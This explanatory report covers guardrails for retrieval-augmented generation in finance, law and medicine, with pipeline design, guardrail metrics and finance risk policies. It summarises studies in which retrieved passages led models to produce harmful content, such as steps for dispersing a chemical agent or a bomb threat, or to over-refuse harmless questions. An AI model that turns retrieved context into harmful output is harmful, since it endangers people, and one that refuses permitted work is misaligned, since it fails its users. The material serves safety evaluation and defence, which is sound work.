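# Guardrails and operating procedures for retrieval-augmented generation in high-stakes domains

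## How retrieval-augmented generation works and where guardrails act

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method in which a language model answers a question using documents fetched for that question. A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, so it has no access to a filing made after training ended, or to anything that was never public, such as a client's records. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the term in 2020, and *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG as the default way to adapt a model to knowledge it does not hold. The main alternative is to train the model further on the new material. This requires access to the model's internal parameters, which vendors of closed models do not expose, and it can damage the model's existing abilities.

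Banks, investment firms, hospitals and law firms use RAG to search large private archives, often in work where a bad answer can break a rule or harm a client. They therefore build protections around the base model, the general language model that writes the answer. Some are guardrails, which are automatic checks that can block, change or escalate a question, a retrieved document or an answer. Others are operating procedures, which specify who does what, when, and with what authority.

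### High-stakes, knowledge-intensive domains

A domain is high-stakes when errors can cause serious harm, and knowledge-intensive when judging an answer takes specialist knowledge. Finance is both. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the duties relevant to an AI system in this field. A US investment adviser may owe clients a fiduciary duty, which means putting the client's interest ahead of the firm's own. An investment firm's marketing must not contain untrue, unsubstantiated or misleading statements, or omissions that change the meaning. A supervisor must approve some messages to large groups of clients before they are sent.

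Under rules like these, a true answer can still be improper. For example, a system that accurately reports an unannounced merger has disclosed material non-public information (MNPI), which is undisclosed information that could move the price of a security. A general-purpose test for truthfulness or politeness would not detect the problem.

Users are also badly placed to catch mistakes. A patient usually cannot judge a drug dose, and a financial analyst could read the whole contract but uses the system to avoid doing so. FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026), a shared catalogue of risks and mitigations from members of the Fintech Open Source Foundation, lists hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and unpredictable model behavior among the obstacles to safe deployment in finance.

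### A loan agreement and its amendment

Suppose an analyst at an investment firm asks whether a company's loan agreement lets it pay a dividend this year. Lenders often restrict dividends because cash paid to shareholders can't be used to repay the loan. The firm's document collection, the stored texts from which the system may retrieve, contains the original agreement and a later amendment. The original agreement permits dividends, but the amendment suspends them until the end of next year, so the correct answer is no.

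This case is ordinary. *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting* (Roberts, 2014) used company filings to show that the typical bank loan is renegotiated five times, or about every nine months. Each renegotiation significantly changes the price, maturity, amount and covenants (the borrower's promises to the lender). Bidder, Crouzet and colleagues, in a Federal Reserve working paper, likewise say that loan terms often change after the loan begins. Evertec's *Sixth Amendment to Credit Agreement* (2026) modified a contract that was less than three and a half years old. Amendments can also suspend dividends. The trade magazine ABF Journal reported one that barred the oilfield services company Superior Energy Services from paying dividends or buying back shares until September 30, 2017.

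### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, or chunks, because a whole contract is too long to search well. The simplest method cuts the text after a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and lets neighboring chunks overlap a little. It is fast and predictable, but as Tang and colleagues point out, it can split an idea across chunks. In a loan agreement, that might separate the sentence permitting dividends from the sentence setting conditions on them.

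The software then builds an index of the chunks. A sparse index records the terms in each chunk and supports exact matching, which works well for names and identifiers. A dense index stores each chunk as a vector, a long list of numbers, computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Loan agreements commonly cover dividends under "restricted payments", so an exact search for "dividend" could miss a clause that a dense search would find. Many systems run both searches and merge the rankings.

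When a question arrives, the retriever, the component that selects the documents most relevant to it, scores the chunks and returns the top few. A dense retriever typically turns the question into a vector A and compares it with each chunk's vector B by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The score is high when the two vectors point the same way, but it doesn't account for a document's date or whether the document is still in force. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (Chakraborty and Guha, 2026) illustrates this problem with a made-up construction contract. A clause requires Grade 25 concrete, an amendment raises the requirement to Grade 30, and a later addendum raises it to Grade 40 for the structure in question. A search for the required grade returns all three passages because they all match the question, but it doesn't indicate that only the last one binds the builder.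 The same problem arises with the loan agreement and its amendment.

A second component, a reranker, may then reorder the candidates with a slower and more careful comparison. Selection matters because sending everything to the model is not a free alternative: models use very long inputs poorly and tend to neglect material in the middle. Finally, a template joins the surviving passages to an instruction and the question, and the base model writes its answer. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, express this last step as a formula, which in simplified notation reads:

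r = G(i, D, q)

Here G is the base model, i the instruction, D the set of retrieved documents, q the question and r the answer. The instruction typically tells the model to answer only from the supplied documents. Without retrieval, the formula becomes r = G(i′, q), where i′ is a different instruction, and the model relies on what it learned in training.

Because D depends on q, rewording the question can change the evidence, and with it the answer, even when the model stays the same. The instruction i is only more input text, and nothing forces G to follow it. This is part of the reason a safe model with safe documents can still give an unsafe answer, as An and colleagues found. In the loan case, if D contains the original clause but not the amendment, even a model that follows its instruction perfectly will answer yes.

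In a newer form, often called agentic RAG, the model directs the search. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (2026), a benchmark study of such systems, describes a loop in which the model reasons over what it has found, then either issues another search query or stops and writes the final answer. For the loan question, a model that has read the original clause might then search for amendments to it, which a single fixed retrieval could not do. It might also stop searching too early. Each extra round takes time. Tang and colleagues cite one system that took 0.35 seconds per question with no retrieval, about 3 seconds with one retrieval and about 27 with several. They judge that a fixed sequence may still be cheaper and more reliable for simpler questions. Agentic RAG changes the design of protections because the model now writes search queries no person has seen, and D grows during the run.

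### Where a protection can act

Guardrail software follows the stages of the pipeline. *Guardrail Types*, in NVIDIA's documentation for its NeMo Guardrails library, separates checks on user input, retrieved passages, the course of a conversation, calls to outside tools, and model output. Input and output checks are the most common. A firm can also act outside the running software, by controlling the document collection before users ask questions and by reviewing answers and keeping records.

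| Point | What a protection can do there | What could go wrong with the loan question |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Control what enters the collection, who may read it and which version is in force | The amendment never reached the collection, or nothing links it to the clause it replaces |
| Question | Block or redirect requests that the firm's rules forbid | The analyst adds "and should we buy the shares?", which turns a lookup into a request for investment advice |
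| Retrieved set | Remove passages that are irrelevant, untrustworthy or closed to this user | Only the original clause comes back, or a confidential memo from another team's deal comes back with it |
| Answer | Compare statements with the passages, then correct, block or decline | The system gives a confident yes and cites a real clause that no longer applies |
| Human reviewer | Approve, correct or reject the answer before anyone relies on it | The reviewer sees the answer and the cited clause, finds that they agree, and approves |
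| Stored record | Preserve the question, passages, checks, answer and decision | Months later, the firm cannot establish which version of the agreement the system retrieved |

Later checks tend to miss errors made early. If the amendment is missing from the retrieved set, the wrong answer will still pass a check for groundedness, which tests whether the retrieved documents support the answer's statements. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, argues similarly for layered security because no single mechanism is enough when private information can leak and attackers can interfere at several stages.

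*Carolina Guide* (2026) describes a working system of this kind that answers questions about a university's academic policies. One component screens each question and refuses prohibited types with a fixed message before any retrieval happens. Constraints in the prompt and a required output structure limit the model while it writes. A policy guardrail then checks the draft, correcting minor violations and rejecting the draft for major ones. The system logs every guardrail event. The designers found that strict screening also blocked legitimate questions that happened to contain a forbidden term, so they had the system look for related permitted material and offer the user a rephrased question. A financial guardrail that blocks forecasts could similarly block a question containing the words "pay a dividend this year", even though the analyst is asking about a contract rather than requesting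 a forecast.

### Training, guardrails and procedures

Developers of base models train some protections into the model itself, for example by rewarding it for refusing dangerous requests. This changes G in the formula. The measures in the table leave G unchanged and act on the model's inputs, its outputs or what people do with those outputs. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of general-purpose AI, describes developers combining safeguards in training, deployment and post-release monitoring so that the failure of one does less damage.

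A firm that rents its base model has little influence over how it is trained. Gehrmann and colleagues observe that building guardrails or limiting access to data may be easier than modifying the model, especially when a vendor supplies it. The firm can also test an added layer separately from the model and rewrite it when a rule changes. The firm writes the instruction i too, but the model that produces the answer also has to interpret it, so the instruction provides no independent check.

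Guardrails can be automatic because someone has decided in advance what should happen when one fires. Suppose a guardrail flags the loan answer because the collection contains a later amendment. Someone has to receive the flag, have the authority to overrule the system, and record the decision. Financial firms have long assigned such duties in written procedures. FINRA's *Supervision*, a guidance page from the body that oversees US brokerage firms, explains that a firm's written supervisory procedures should name who is responsible for each review, what they do, how often they do it and how they document it. FINRA also requires firms to test those procedures at least once a year. A RAG system's operating procedure can specify the same details. If it doesn't, flags are logged but no one is assigned to act on them.

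### Measuring a guardrail

Three measures describe how well a guardrail separates violations from acceptable items. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real violations. Recall is the share of real violations that the guardrail flags. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it flags.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions break the firm's rules, and a guardrail flags 15 of those violations along with 10 acceptable questions. Its precision is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Its recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%, so it misses five violations. Its false positive rate is 10 out of 980, or about 1%, even though 40% of its flags are mistakes.

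This problem gets worse as violations become rarer. Gehrmann and colleagues give an example where the false positive rate is again 1% but only one question in 10,000 is malicious. Even a guardrail that caught every malicious question would block about 100 acceptable ones for each malicious one. They consider such a guardrail unusable.

Precision therefore means little without knowing what share of the questions are violations. If half the questions in the small example were violations, and the guardrail's recall and false positive rate stayed the same, its precision would rise from 60% to about 99%. Test sets often have a similar mix because they come from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system break its rules. In Gehrmann and colleagues' red-teaming data, 5,898 of 10,400 user inputs were unsafe. They therefore measured false positives on a separate set of 649 ordinary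 business questions, which subject-matter experts had written to be in scope and answerable, and which a good guardrail should not flag.

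## Why safe models and safe documents can still produce unsafe answers

Developers usually test a base model's safety by sending it harmful questions with no accompanying text and counting how often it refuses. In a RAG system, the same question arrives with an instruction and retrieved passages. An and colleagues, from Bloomberg and two American universities, found in 2025 that retrieval made answers less safe more often than it made them safer, even though the passages tie the model to sources that the firm has chosen.

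### Eleven models with and without retrieval

The team asked eleven language models from 2023 and 2024 5,592 harmful questions. The models included Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, and two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They answered without documents and again with five paragraphs that a retriever had selected from Wikipedia. Llama Guard 2, a guardrail model from Meta, judged whether the answers were safe. The analysis also separates safe retrieved paragraphs from unsafe ones, so it can compare answers given with no documents, safe documents and unsafe documents.

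Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently with retrieval, mostly for the worse. Without retrieval, for example, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions, or about 17. The rate rose to 7.9% with safe documents and 31.5% with unsafe ones.

The last figure makes it tempting to blame the unsafe documents. However, only 5.3% of the retrieved sets were unsafe, and the other 94.7% were safe. The overall rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by how often each kind of set came back:

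0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% ≈ 9.2%

The share of unsafe answers that came from safe documents is then:

7.5 / 9.2 ≈ 82%

Retrieval raised the rate of unsafe answers about thirtyfold, and most of those answers came from documents that a content filter would have no reason to remove. If a firm removed every unsafe document, and the affected questions then produced unsafe answers at the same rate as the rest, the overall rate would fall only from 9.2% to 7.9%.

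The gap between 7.9% and 31.5% is harder to interpret because the two groups contain different questions. The model might handle the questions that retrieve unsafe text badly even without that text. The rise from 0.3% to 9.2% doesn't have this problem because the questions are the same.

### Models that only look safe

A model can also have a low rate of unsafe answers because it refuses too much. Gemma, an open model from Google, looked safe in the RAG setting, but An and colleagues found that it often refused harmless questions too. A bank couldn't use a model like that because it might refuse to say whether a loan agreement permits a dividend.

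The reason for a refusal matters too. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) distinguish a model that is unwilling to help from one that can't find the answer in its documents. They asked Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, about a particular book's method of causing fatal car accidents. Without documents, the model refused because the request was dangerous. With unrelated documents about gardening, it replied that the documents didn't mention the subject. Both replies are safe, but the second gives little assurance that the model would still refuse if someone later added a document containing the answer.

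Harmful passages among the retrieved text can directly cause models to refuse harmless tasks. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes this problem and introduces 2,970 test cases from medicine, law, chemistry and other fields to measure it.

### How a harmless passage leads to a harmful answer

An and colleagues observed two patterns in the unsafe answers that models gave when the retrieved documents were safe. In one, the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose. For example, a bank's training manual might explain which transactions make staff suspect money laundering. If a user asks how to launder money unnoticed, a model could turn that explanation into a list of transactions to avoid.

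In the other pattern, the model added harmful information that wasn't in the documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser give an example from Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. Without documents, it refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent. When given documents on related topics that lacked the answer, it said they didn't contain the information, then listed steps anyway.

An and colleagues suspect that related text, although harmless, prompts the model to recall unsafe information from its training. Later experiments have given this conjecture some support. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave eight open models web pages related to 320 harmful requests. A judge model scored each response from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average score was 1.80 without a page, 2.66 with a related page and 1.72 with an unrelated one, so relevance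 appears to matter a great deal.

Even pages that argued against the harmful behavior raised the average, to 2.25. In one case, a page for fire wardens about evacuating a building and reporting incidents turned a model's refusal into a detailed bomb threat. The harmful details in such responses were often absent from the page, so the model must have supplied them. When Nawal and colleagues masked the subject-specific words on the pages but left the warnings in place, the models went back to refusing. This fits the recall explanation well, although the pages also differed in length, source and authority, which could explain some of the differences in their effects.

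Prompt length alone is a poor explanation for unsafe answers. Most safety training uses short prompts, so a long one might take the model outside the conditions it was trained for. But when Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested this by supplying random articles on safe subjects, every model was at its safest.

The framing of the task may also contribute. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that an instruction to retrieve and answer shifts a model toward summarizing and away from deciding whether it should answer at all. In agentic systems, Nawal and colleagues found that the average score fell from 2.66 to 2.44 when the model fetched the page in response to a harmless request and received the harmful question only in the next turn. They infer that a model that has already acted on a harmful request becomes less likely to refuse it. The score was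 still well above 1.80, so the order of events explains only part of the rise.

### Replications on other models

Several groups have since also found that retrieval reduced safety, using different questions, documents and judges. Yu and colleagues compared five models with and without access to Wikipedia or the open web. On one set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini refused 96% without retrieval and 85% with Wikipedia. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the refusal rate fell from 96% to 68%. In a separate test with a small Llama model, a single retrieved document caused most of the decline, and adding more made little difference. Better retrieval didn't restore safety. On harmless requests, the team found no significant loss of safety.

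Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, tested simple RAG on 313 harmful instructions from StrongREJECT, a public test set. With retrieval, the share of harmful answers rose from 14% to 51% for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 9% to 17% for Qwen-2.5-14B. For the safest of their four models, a compressed version of Mistral NeMo, it rose from 2% to 11%. Retrieval made much less difference on prompts written to defeat safety training, because most of the models gave harmful answers to most of those even without retrieval.

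The most controlled experiment is *RAG-Safety-Bench*, which asked models the same 346 questions under four conditions: with no documents, with an article containing the harmful answer, with related articles that lacked the answer, and with random safe articles. The researchers supplied the articles directly, so a model couldn't appear safe just because a retriever had failed to find the harmful article. The table shows how often each model's responses conveyed the specific harmful information in the source article.

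| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | Related articles without it | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

An article with the answer made every model far more likely to give it, even though all the articles came from Wikipedia, which most firms would consider a safe source. Related articles without the answer had a much weaker effect. When three automatic judges rated these responses for harm, Gemma, Llama and Ministral scored about the same as they did with no document, or lower. Phi-4 scored slightly above its low no-document level, and only Qwen remained clearly more harmful. Qwen's figure in the table hardly changes, probably because the table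 counts only the answer in the source article, while the judges could also flag harmful details that the model recalled on its own.

These results qualify the claim that safe documents are the main source of the problem. The studies may disagree partly because they define "safe" differently. A neutral encyclopedia paragraph can contain the exact answer to a harmful question without looking harmful, and *RAG-Safety-Bench* would group it with the articles that contain the answer. The studies also gave models different instructions. Indira Saravanan and Fraser told them to use only the supplied documents, whereas Nawal and colleagues asked for a response "based on" the page, which leaves more room for a model's own knowledge. The most cautious reading is that some models become less safe when given relevant but harmless text, and nearly all do when the text contains the answer.

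Commercial models have had less testing. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left them out because asking the questions would have broken the vendors' terms of service. Nawal and colleagues tested six closed models with pages that argued against the harmful behavior, and all six became more harmful. The increase was under 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models, compared with 0.45 for the open models. A buyer therefore can't assume that a commercial model is as vulnerable as the open ones, or that it is unaffected. All of these models are at least a generation behind the ones a firm would choose from at the end of 2026.

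### How much the measurements can bear

All of these studies rely on automatic judges, which often disagree. Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared three judges using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The pairs scored 0.66, 0.48 and 0.47. The differences were especially large on financial subjects. WildGuard flagged 23.0% of responses to questions about financial crime, Llama Guard 3 flagged 17.2% and ShieldGemma flagged 0.8%. A figure such as 9.2% therefore depends heavily on the judge. The finding that the rate rose is more reliable, because the trends across the four conditions were similar with all three judges.

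Retrieved text can also affect guardrail models that check answers. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports that adding retrieved passages to the input changed these models' verdicts in 8.4% of cases, mostly from correct to incorrect.

A bigger limitation for banks and hospitals is that the test questions are about weapons, violence, fraud, self-harm and similar subjects. *RAG-Safety-Bench* leaves out specialized advice, such as legal or medical, because the category is often poorly defined and depends on context. None of the rates above measures how often a RAG system would recommend a share to the wrong client or reveal MNPI. Developers train models to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, but they have little reason to train a general-purpose model to refuse questions about which shares to buy. For many finance-specific violations, retrieval may therefore have hardly any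 trained refusal to weaken, and the violation rate could be high with or without documents.

### Safety training with retrieval

If safety training fails because it didn't include retrieval, one remedy is to include it. Zhan and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. They trained the model on about 79,000 ordinary questions and about 12,000 harmful instructions, and let it search Wikipedia for both. The model earned a reward for answering ordinary questions correctly and for responding to harmful instructions in a way that was safe and still useful, for example by explaining the law. It also gained reward for each safe search query and lost reward for each unsafe one.

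They compared the result with the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only to answer accurately. On StrongREJECT, the rate of harmful answers fell from 36.3% to 0.2%, while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same. Removing unsafe documents from the accuracy-trained model's search results only reduced the rate to 35.2%. This agrees with the calculation for Llama-3-8B, where a perfect document filter would not have prevented most of the unsafe answers.

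The 0.2% figure warrants caution. The same judge model supplied the training reward and the evaluation labels, so the system may have partly learned what that judge accepts. The system also searched on only 5% of the StrongREJECT instructions, down from 69%. The method worked less well on a 3-billion-parameter model, which still gave harmful answers to 15% of the StrongREJECT instructions and 49% of the prompts written to defeat safety training.

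Training a model to search can make it less safe if the training doesn't reward safety. Zhan and colleagues found that accuracy-only training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful answers from 27% to 36%. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) reports a similar loss of safety and traces it to a gradual shift in the model's internal state toward harmful searches. Penalizing that shift restored the original level of safety within 200 training steps and preserved accuracy. The training method in *COMPASS* (2026) covers the steps of the search as well as the final answer, because a capable model can still split a harmful request into searches that each look innocent.

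A firm that runs an open model could use these repairs. Whether or not it does, it should repeat its safety tests after training the model to search. A firm that rents a closed model depends on the vendor to have done something similar.

### Choosing and instructing a base model

A vendor's safety scores are reasonable for drawing up a shortlist. An and colleagues concluded that the safest model without retrieval is likely to be the safest with it, and in *RAG-Safety-Bench* Phi-4 came first in both settings. Qwen was the exception, ranking third of five without documents but last when given either an article containing the answer or related articles. The final choice should therefore rest on a test with the firm's own instruction and documents. Running each question without documents, with related documents and with documents that contain the forbidden answer would show which of these conditions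 leads to unsafe answers. The test also needs ordinary business questions, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would score best. Attack prompts designed for models without retrieval are a weak substitute, since An and colleagues found that they work less well on RAG systems.

The instruction to answer only from the supplied documents is worth including because it discourages a model from adding its own knowledge. Some models follow it strictly. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model given true but irrelevant passages declined to answer in all 147 runs, even on questions it could answer from memory. It also declined when the retriever missed the right passage. On questions about well-known people and things, it was about six percentage points less accurate with its ordinary retrieved passages than with none. Strictness is usually still worthwhile for a loan agreement,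 because a general model's memory is no substitute for the contract. But Qwen's answer about the chemical agent shows that a model can acknowledge the gap in its documents and fill it anyway, so a firm has to check that its chosen model follows the instruction.

The same instruction does not stop a model from repeating a forbidden answer that appears in its documents. The models in *RAG-Safety-Bench* were following it when they passed on the harmful information in 41% to 91% of cases. A bank has the same problem with a confidential deal memo. To keep the memo's contents out of an answer, the bank must restrict what the model may retrieve or check what it writes.

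Adding a safety reminder to the instruction helps somewhat. Yu and colleagues told their systems to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check the answer afterward. With Wikipedia access, this raised the small Qwen model's refusals from 68% to 84%, still short of the 96% without retrieval. But GPT-4o-mini's refusals fell from 85% to 76%, although the margins of error overlap.

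If a fixed retrieval step is good enough for the task, it may also be slightly safer than letting the model fetch documents. In Nawal and colleagues' tests, the average harm score was 2.47 when software placed the page directly in the prompt and 2.66 when the model fetched the same page itself. The difference varied between models and reversed for three of the eight, so this too is worth measuring on the model the firm intends to use.

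## Setting the rules for a specific domain and use

A firm has to decide what counts as a violation before it can measure violations. It records that decision in a risk policy, a written list of the categories of content that a system must not accept or produce. The firm can base the policy on laws and professional codes, but these are rarely specific enough to determine whether a particular sentence is allowed. For example, a reviewer can't tell from a duty to serve the client's best interest whether the system may add that a dividend suspension "looks temporary". The policy has to be precise enough that a guardrail model and two different reviewers would usually reach the same judgment.

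### Three kinds of firm and three sources of risk

Gehrmann and colleagues, most of whom work at Bloomberg, wrote such a policy for investment management and capital markets. They start with the type of firm because different types have different duties. Buy-side firms, such as mutual funds, pension funds and wealth managers, invest for themselves or for clients, and may owe those clients a fiduciary duty. Sell-side firms, such as brokers and investment banks, arrange trades between buyers and sellers. In the United States, a broker must act in a retail client's best interest, a somewhat weaker duty than a fiduciary's, and owes institutional clients even less. Technology vendors sell software and data to both types of firm. Financial regulators have historically not supervised vendors directly, but a vendor that acts like an adviser or a broker may come under the rules for advisers or brokers.

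The same output can be routine at one firm and a serious problem at another. Recommending a share is ordinary business for a wealth manager's system, though the recommendation must still suit the client. If a vendor's system does this, the vendor may have unintentionally started providing financial advice.

Gehrmann and colleagues then group the rules by three sources of risk. The first is the provenance of information, meaning where it came from and what the firm may do with it. Anti-money-laundering law makes firms collect passports and birth certificates, while privacy law restricts how they use them. An investment bank may also hold material non-public information about several companies at once. The second is communication, because brokers' statements to clients must be fair and balanced and give a sound basis for judging an investment. The third is investment activity, where a system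 could help someone manipulate a price or trade on inside information.

The resulting policy has 14 categories. Some, such as offensive language, defamation and discrimination, would suit almost any business. The table shows those that a general-purpose policy would most likely lack or define differently.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential disclosure | Sensitive non-public information about a business or person, except identifying data, which has its own category | A user asks which unannounced products a company will release next year |
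| Financial services impartiality | Advice to buy, sell or hold; price forecasts; rankings of investments; suggested brokers, trading partners or strategies | A user asks whether to buy a particular fund today |
| Financial services misconduct | Non-public information, coordination between market participants, market manipulation and bribery | A user asks for consultants who could provide access to a company's trading desk |
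| Counterfactual narrative | Content built on a false or fictional premise | A user asks how a named person caused the opioid crisis |
| Jurisdiction-specific risk | Local rules that change a category or add one | One country's definition of personal data is wider than another's |
| Product-specific risk | Considerations that depend on the product and its use | Abusive language is acceptable in a tool that quotes social media but not in a research assistant |

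The counterfactual narrative category needs an exception for business hypotheticals. An analyst who asks what lenders could do if a company broke its debt limit is doing normal work. The last two categories in the table are closer to placeholders that each firm has to fill in for its own markets and products.

A policy also has to specify how much text a reviewer should read. Gehrmann and colleagues give the example of an answer saying that a certain company "is great at that". The answer seems harmless on its own, but the user had asked for an accounting firm that would help them avoid audits.

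### Why a disclaimer may not be enough

General-purpose chatbots often add a disclaimer when asked financial questions. The safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, accepts financial advice that carries one. Gehrmann and colleagues think this may be a sensible baseline for the provider of a general model but may not match the rules for regulated firms.

European law shows the difficulty. Under MiFID II, the European Union's main law on investment services, a firm that gives investment advice generally needs authorization and must make sure that its recommendations suit the client. ESMA's *Supervisory briefing on understanding the definition of advice under MiFID II* (2023), non-binding guidance from the EU's securities regulator, breaks the definition into five tests. A communication is investment advice only if it meets all of them:

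1. It recommends a course of action, openly or by implication.
2. The recommendation concerns a transaction in a financial instrument, such as a share or bond.
3. The firm presents it as suitable for the person, or bases it on that person's circumstances.
4. It isn't addressed exclusively to the public.
5. The person receives it as an investor or potential investor, or as an agent for one.

According to ESMA, a firm can't avoid these tests just by describing its service as "non-advised" in its documents. The classification depends on whether a reasonable observer would take the communication as a personal recommendation. ESMA's guidance also covers automated systems that deal with clients.

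The first test separates information from advice. Information is facts and figures given without comment or value judgment about what they mean for the investor's decision. A recommendation contains a suggestion, which can be implicit. ESMA's examples of recommendations include presenting one preselected product as "best in class" with a list of its awards, and telling a client that similar investors are buying something. Its examples of information include company news, share prices and an explanation of an investment's terms and conditions, although context can turn any of these into a recommendation.

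Disclaimers are still useful for some sensitive questions. Gehrmann and colleagues describe a system that gives quick overviews of companies and so has to answer questions about lawsuits or child labor. Many general-purpose policies would treat those subjects as violations, while financial experts might judge the questions appropriate. A disclaimer on the answer could be enough in these cases, and the firm could block only questions that seek material nonpublic information (MNPI).

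The boundary also differs between countries and changes over time. The UK has introduced a category called targeted support, for suggestions aimed at groups of consumers in similar situations. The board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, made the rules final on February 26, 2026, according to the FCA's web page *Advice Guidance Boundary Review*. The boundary may also change for general-purpose chatbots. *The Mills Review* from the FCA reports that about 26% of UK adults trust such tools for financial advice, although few realize that formal routes to recourse won't apply. The review recommended that the FCA examine within three to six months how the boundary applies to these models, but left open whether anything should change, according to the law firm Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). A rule about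 advice therefore needs a stated jurisdiction and a date for its next review.

### Deriving categories from regulations

Gehrmann and colleagues relied on a general understanding of financial rules and on earlier safety policies, whereas Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FinGuard*, worked directly from the text of regulations. They gave a language model 3,120 public documents from China's main financial regulators and had it extract "compliance points", such as prohibited behaviors and examples of violations. They then converted the points to vectors, clustered similar ones, and summarized the clusters as draft categories. Three senior financial experts separated overlapping categories, such as illegal fundraising and unauthorized investment advice, and added subcategories that the extraction had missed, settling disagreements by discussion. The final list has 11 categories and 35 subcategories.

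The Chinese list looks quite different from the Bloomberg list. Both cover leaked data and market manipulation, but the Chinese list also includes abusive debt collection, loan funds spent on the wrong purpose, fake bank accounts and the misuse of official seals. It has no category for defamation or for straying off topic. The lists differ partly because the Chinese one covers retail banking, which Gehrmann and colleagues left out. The other differences probably come from the method, because regulators publish rules about lending and record-keeping but leave firms to manage bad publicity themselves.

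A list derived this way should be easier to defend if the firm records which regulation each category came from. Its weakness is that regulations mostly cover how institutions behave. Subcategories such as poor pre-loan checks and insecure data storage describe failures by institutions, and an answer can only help someone commit or hide them.

Dou and colleagues therefore needed a second set of rules to apply the categories to text. A question is a violation only if it seeks, explicitly or implicitly, to break a financial regulation. An answer is a violation if it gives specific methods or steps for breaking one, even if it presents them as hypothetical or educational. An answer that refuses but then supplies part of the forbidden information is also a violation. The rules apply separately to questions and answers because one can be a violation when the other is not. In 2.9% of the team's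 expert-labeled examples, the question was acceptable but the answer was not.

The team also rewrote each violating question as an acceptable one with similar wording. "How to fabricate financial statements" became "How to identify fabricated financial statements". A list of banned topics would block both. The second question is still a problem for the rule about answers, because an auditor has to learn how people fabricate accounts to spot fabricated ones. A firm whose users include auditors would need an exception and would have to decide how much detail to allow.

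The list covers one country at one point in time. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that it will need regular updates as regulators revise their rules.

### Starting from the use

The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025) focuses on how much protection a bank needs for a particular system, which neither list covers. Ten banks helped write it, with support from the consultancy Accenture and Singapore's financial regulator. The association uses "guardrail" to include staff training and human review as well as automatic checks.

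The method has four main steps. A bank identifies the use, such as translation, coding or document summarization. It lists the inherent risks, meaning those present before any protection. It selects guardrails in proportion to how likely and how damaging those risks are. It then turns each guardrail into specific controls. For example, summarization carries a risk of hallucination. Filtering is one guardrail against that risk, and a tool that checks each output before the user sees it is a control that implements filtering. The association lists seven types of use, ten risks and nine guardrails. It advises against any use that isn't worth the cost of protecting properly.

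One of its two worked cases is document extraction and summarization, which is close to what the loan-agreement system does. A summary may be inaccurate or invented, or may sound certain when its sources are thin or contradictory. Errors may persist because no one checks the output, and users may rely on it because they don't know its limits. If the sources include unfiltered web pages, the output may also be offensive.

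The risk of summarizing a document depends on how people use the summary. Summarizing internal documents for everyday office work may carry very little risk. The association rates the risk as high when people use a summary for an underwriting decision or a "know your customer" check, in which a bank verifies who its customers are.

Several of the suggested controls are easy to put in place. The bank can tell the model to cite its sources and express a reasonable level of confidence, and can set its temperature to zero to minimize randomness in its word choice. It can also label the summary as AI-generated and give users a way to report mistakes. Before release, testers should check that leading questions don't distort the summary. An expert should review a sample of summaries from time to time.

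For riskier uses, the bank could also add a tool that measures how closely the summary's meaning matches the source and regenerates irrelevant content, or train the model further on summaries written by people. For very high-risk uses, the association suggests considering a mandatory human check of all extracted data.

An investment firm using this method would probably rate the loan-agreement system as high-risk if its answers feed investment decisions. But the similarity tool, like a groundedness check, would not detect that an amendment is missing.

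The handbook also has gaps as a risk policy. It leaves data leakage to the association's other committees and doesn't define investment advice. A bank could use it to decide how strict to be, but would need something like the Bloomberg list to specify what its system must not disclose or recommend.

### What changes in medicine and law

Professional codes are another starting point. *TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the American Medical Association's ethical principles, the American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers and the CFA Institute's standards for investment professionals. It contains requests that would violate these codes, and experts linked each request to a specific clause.

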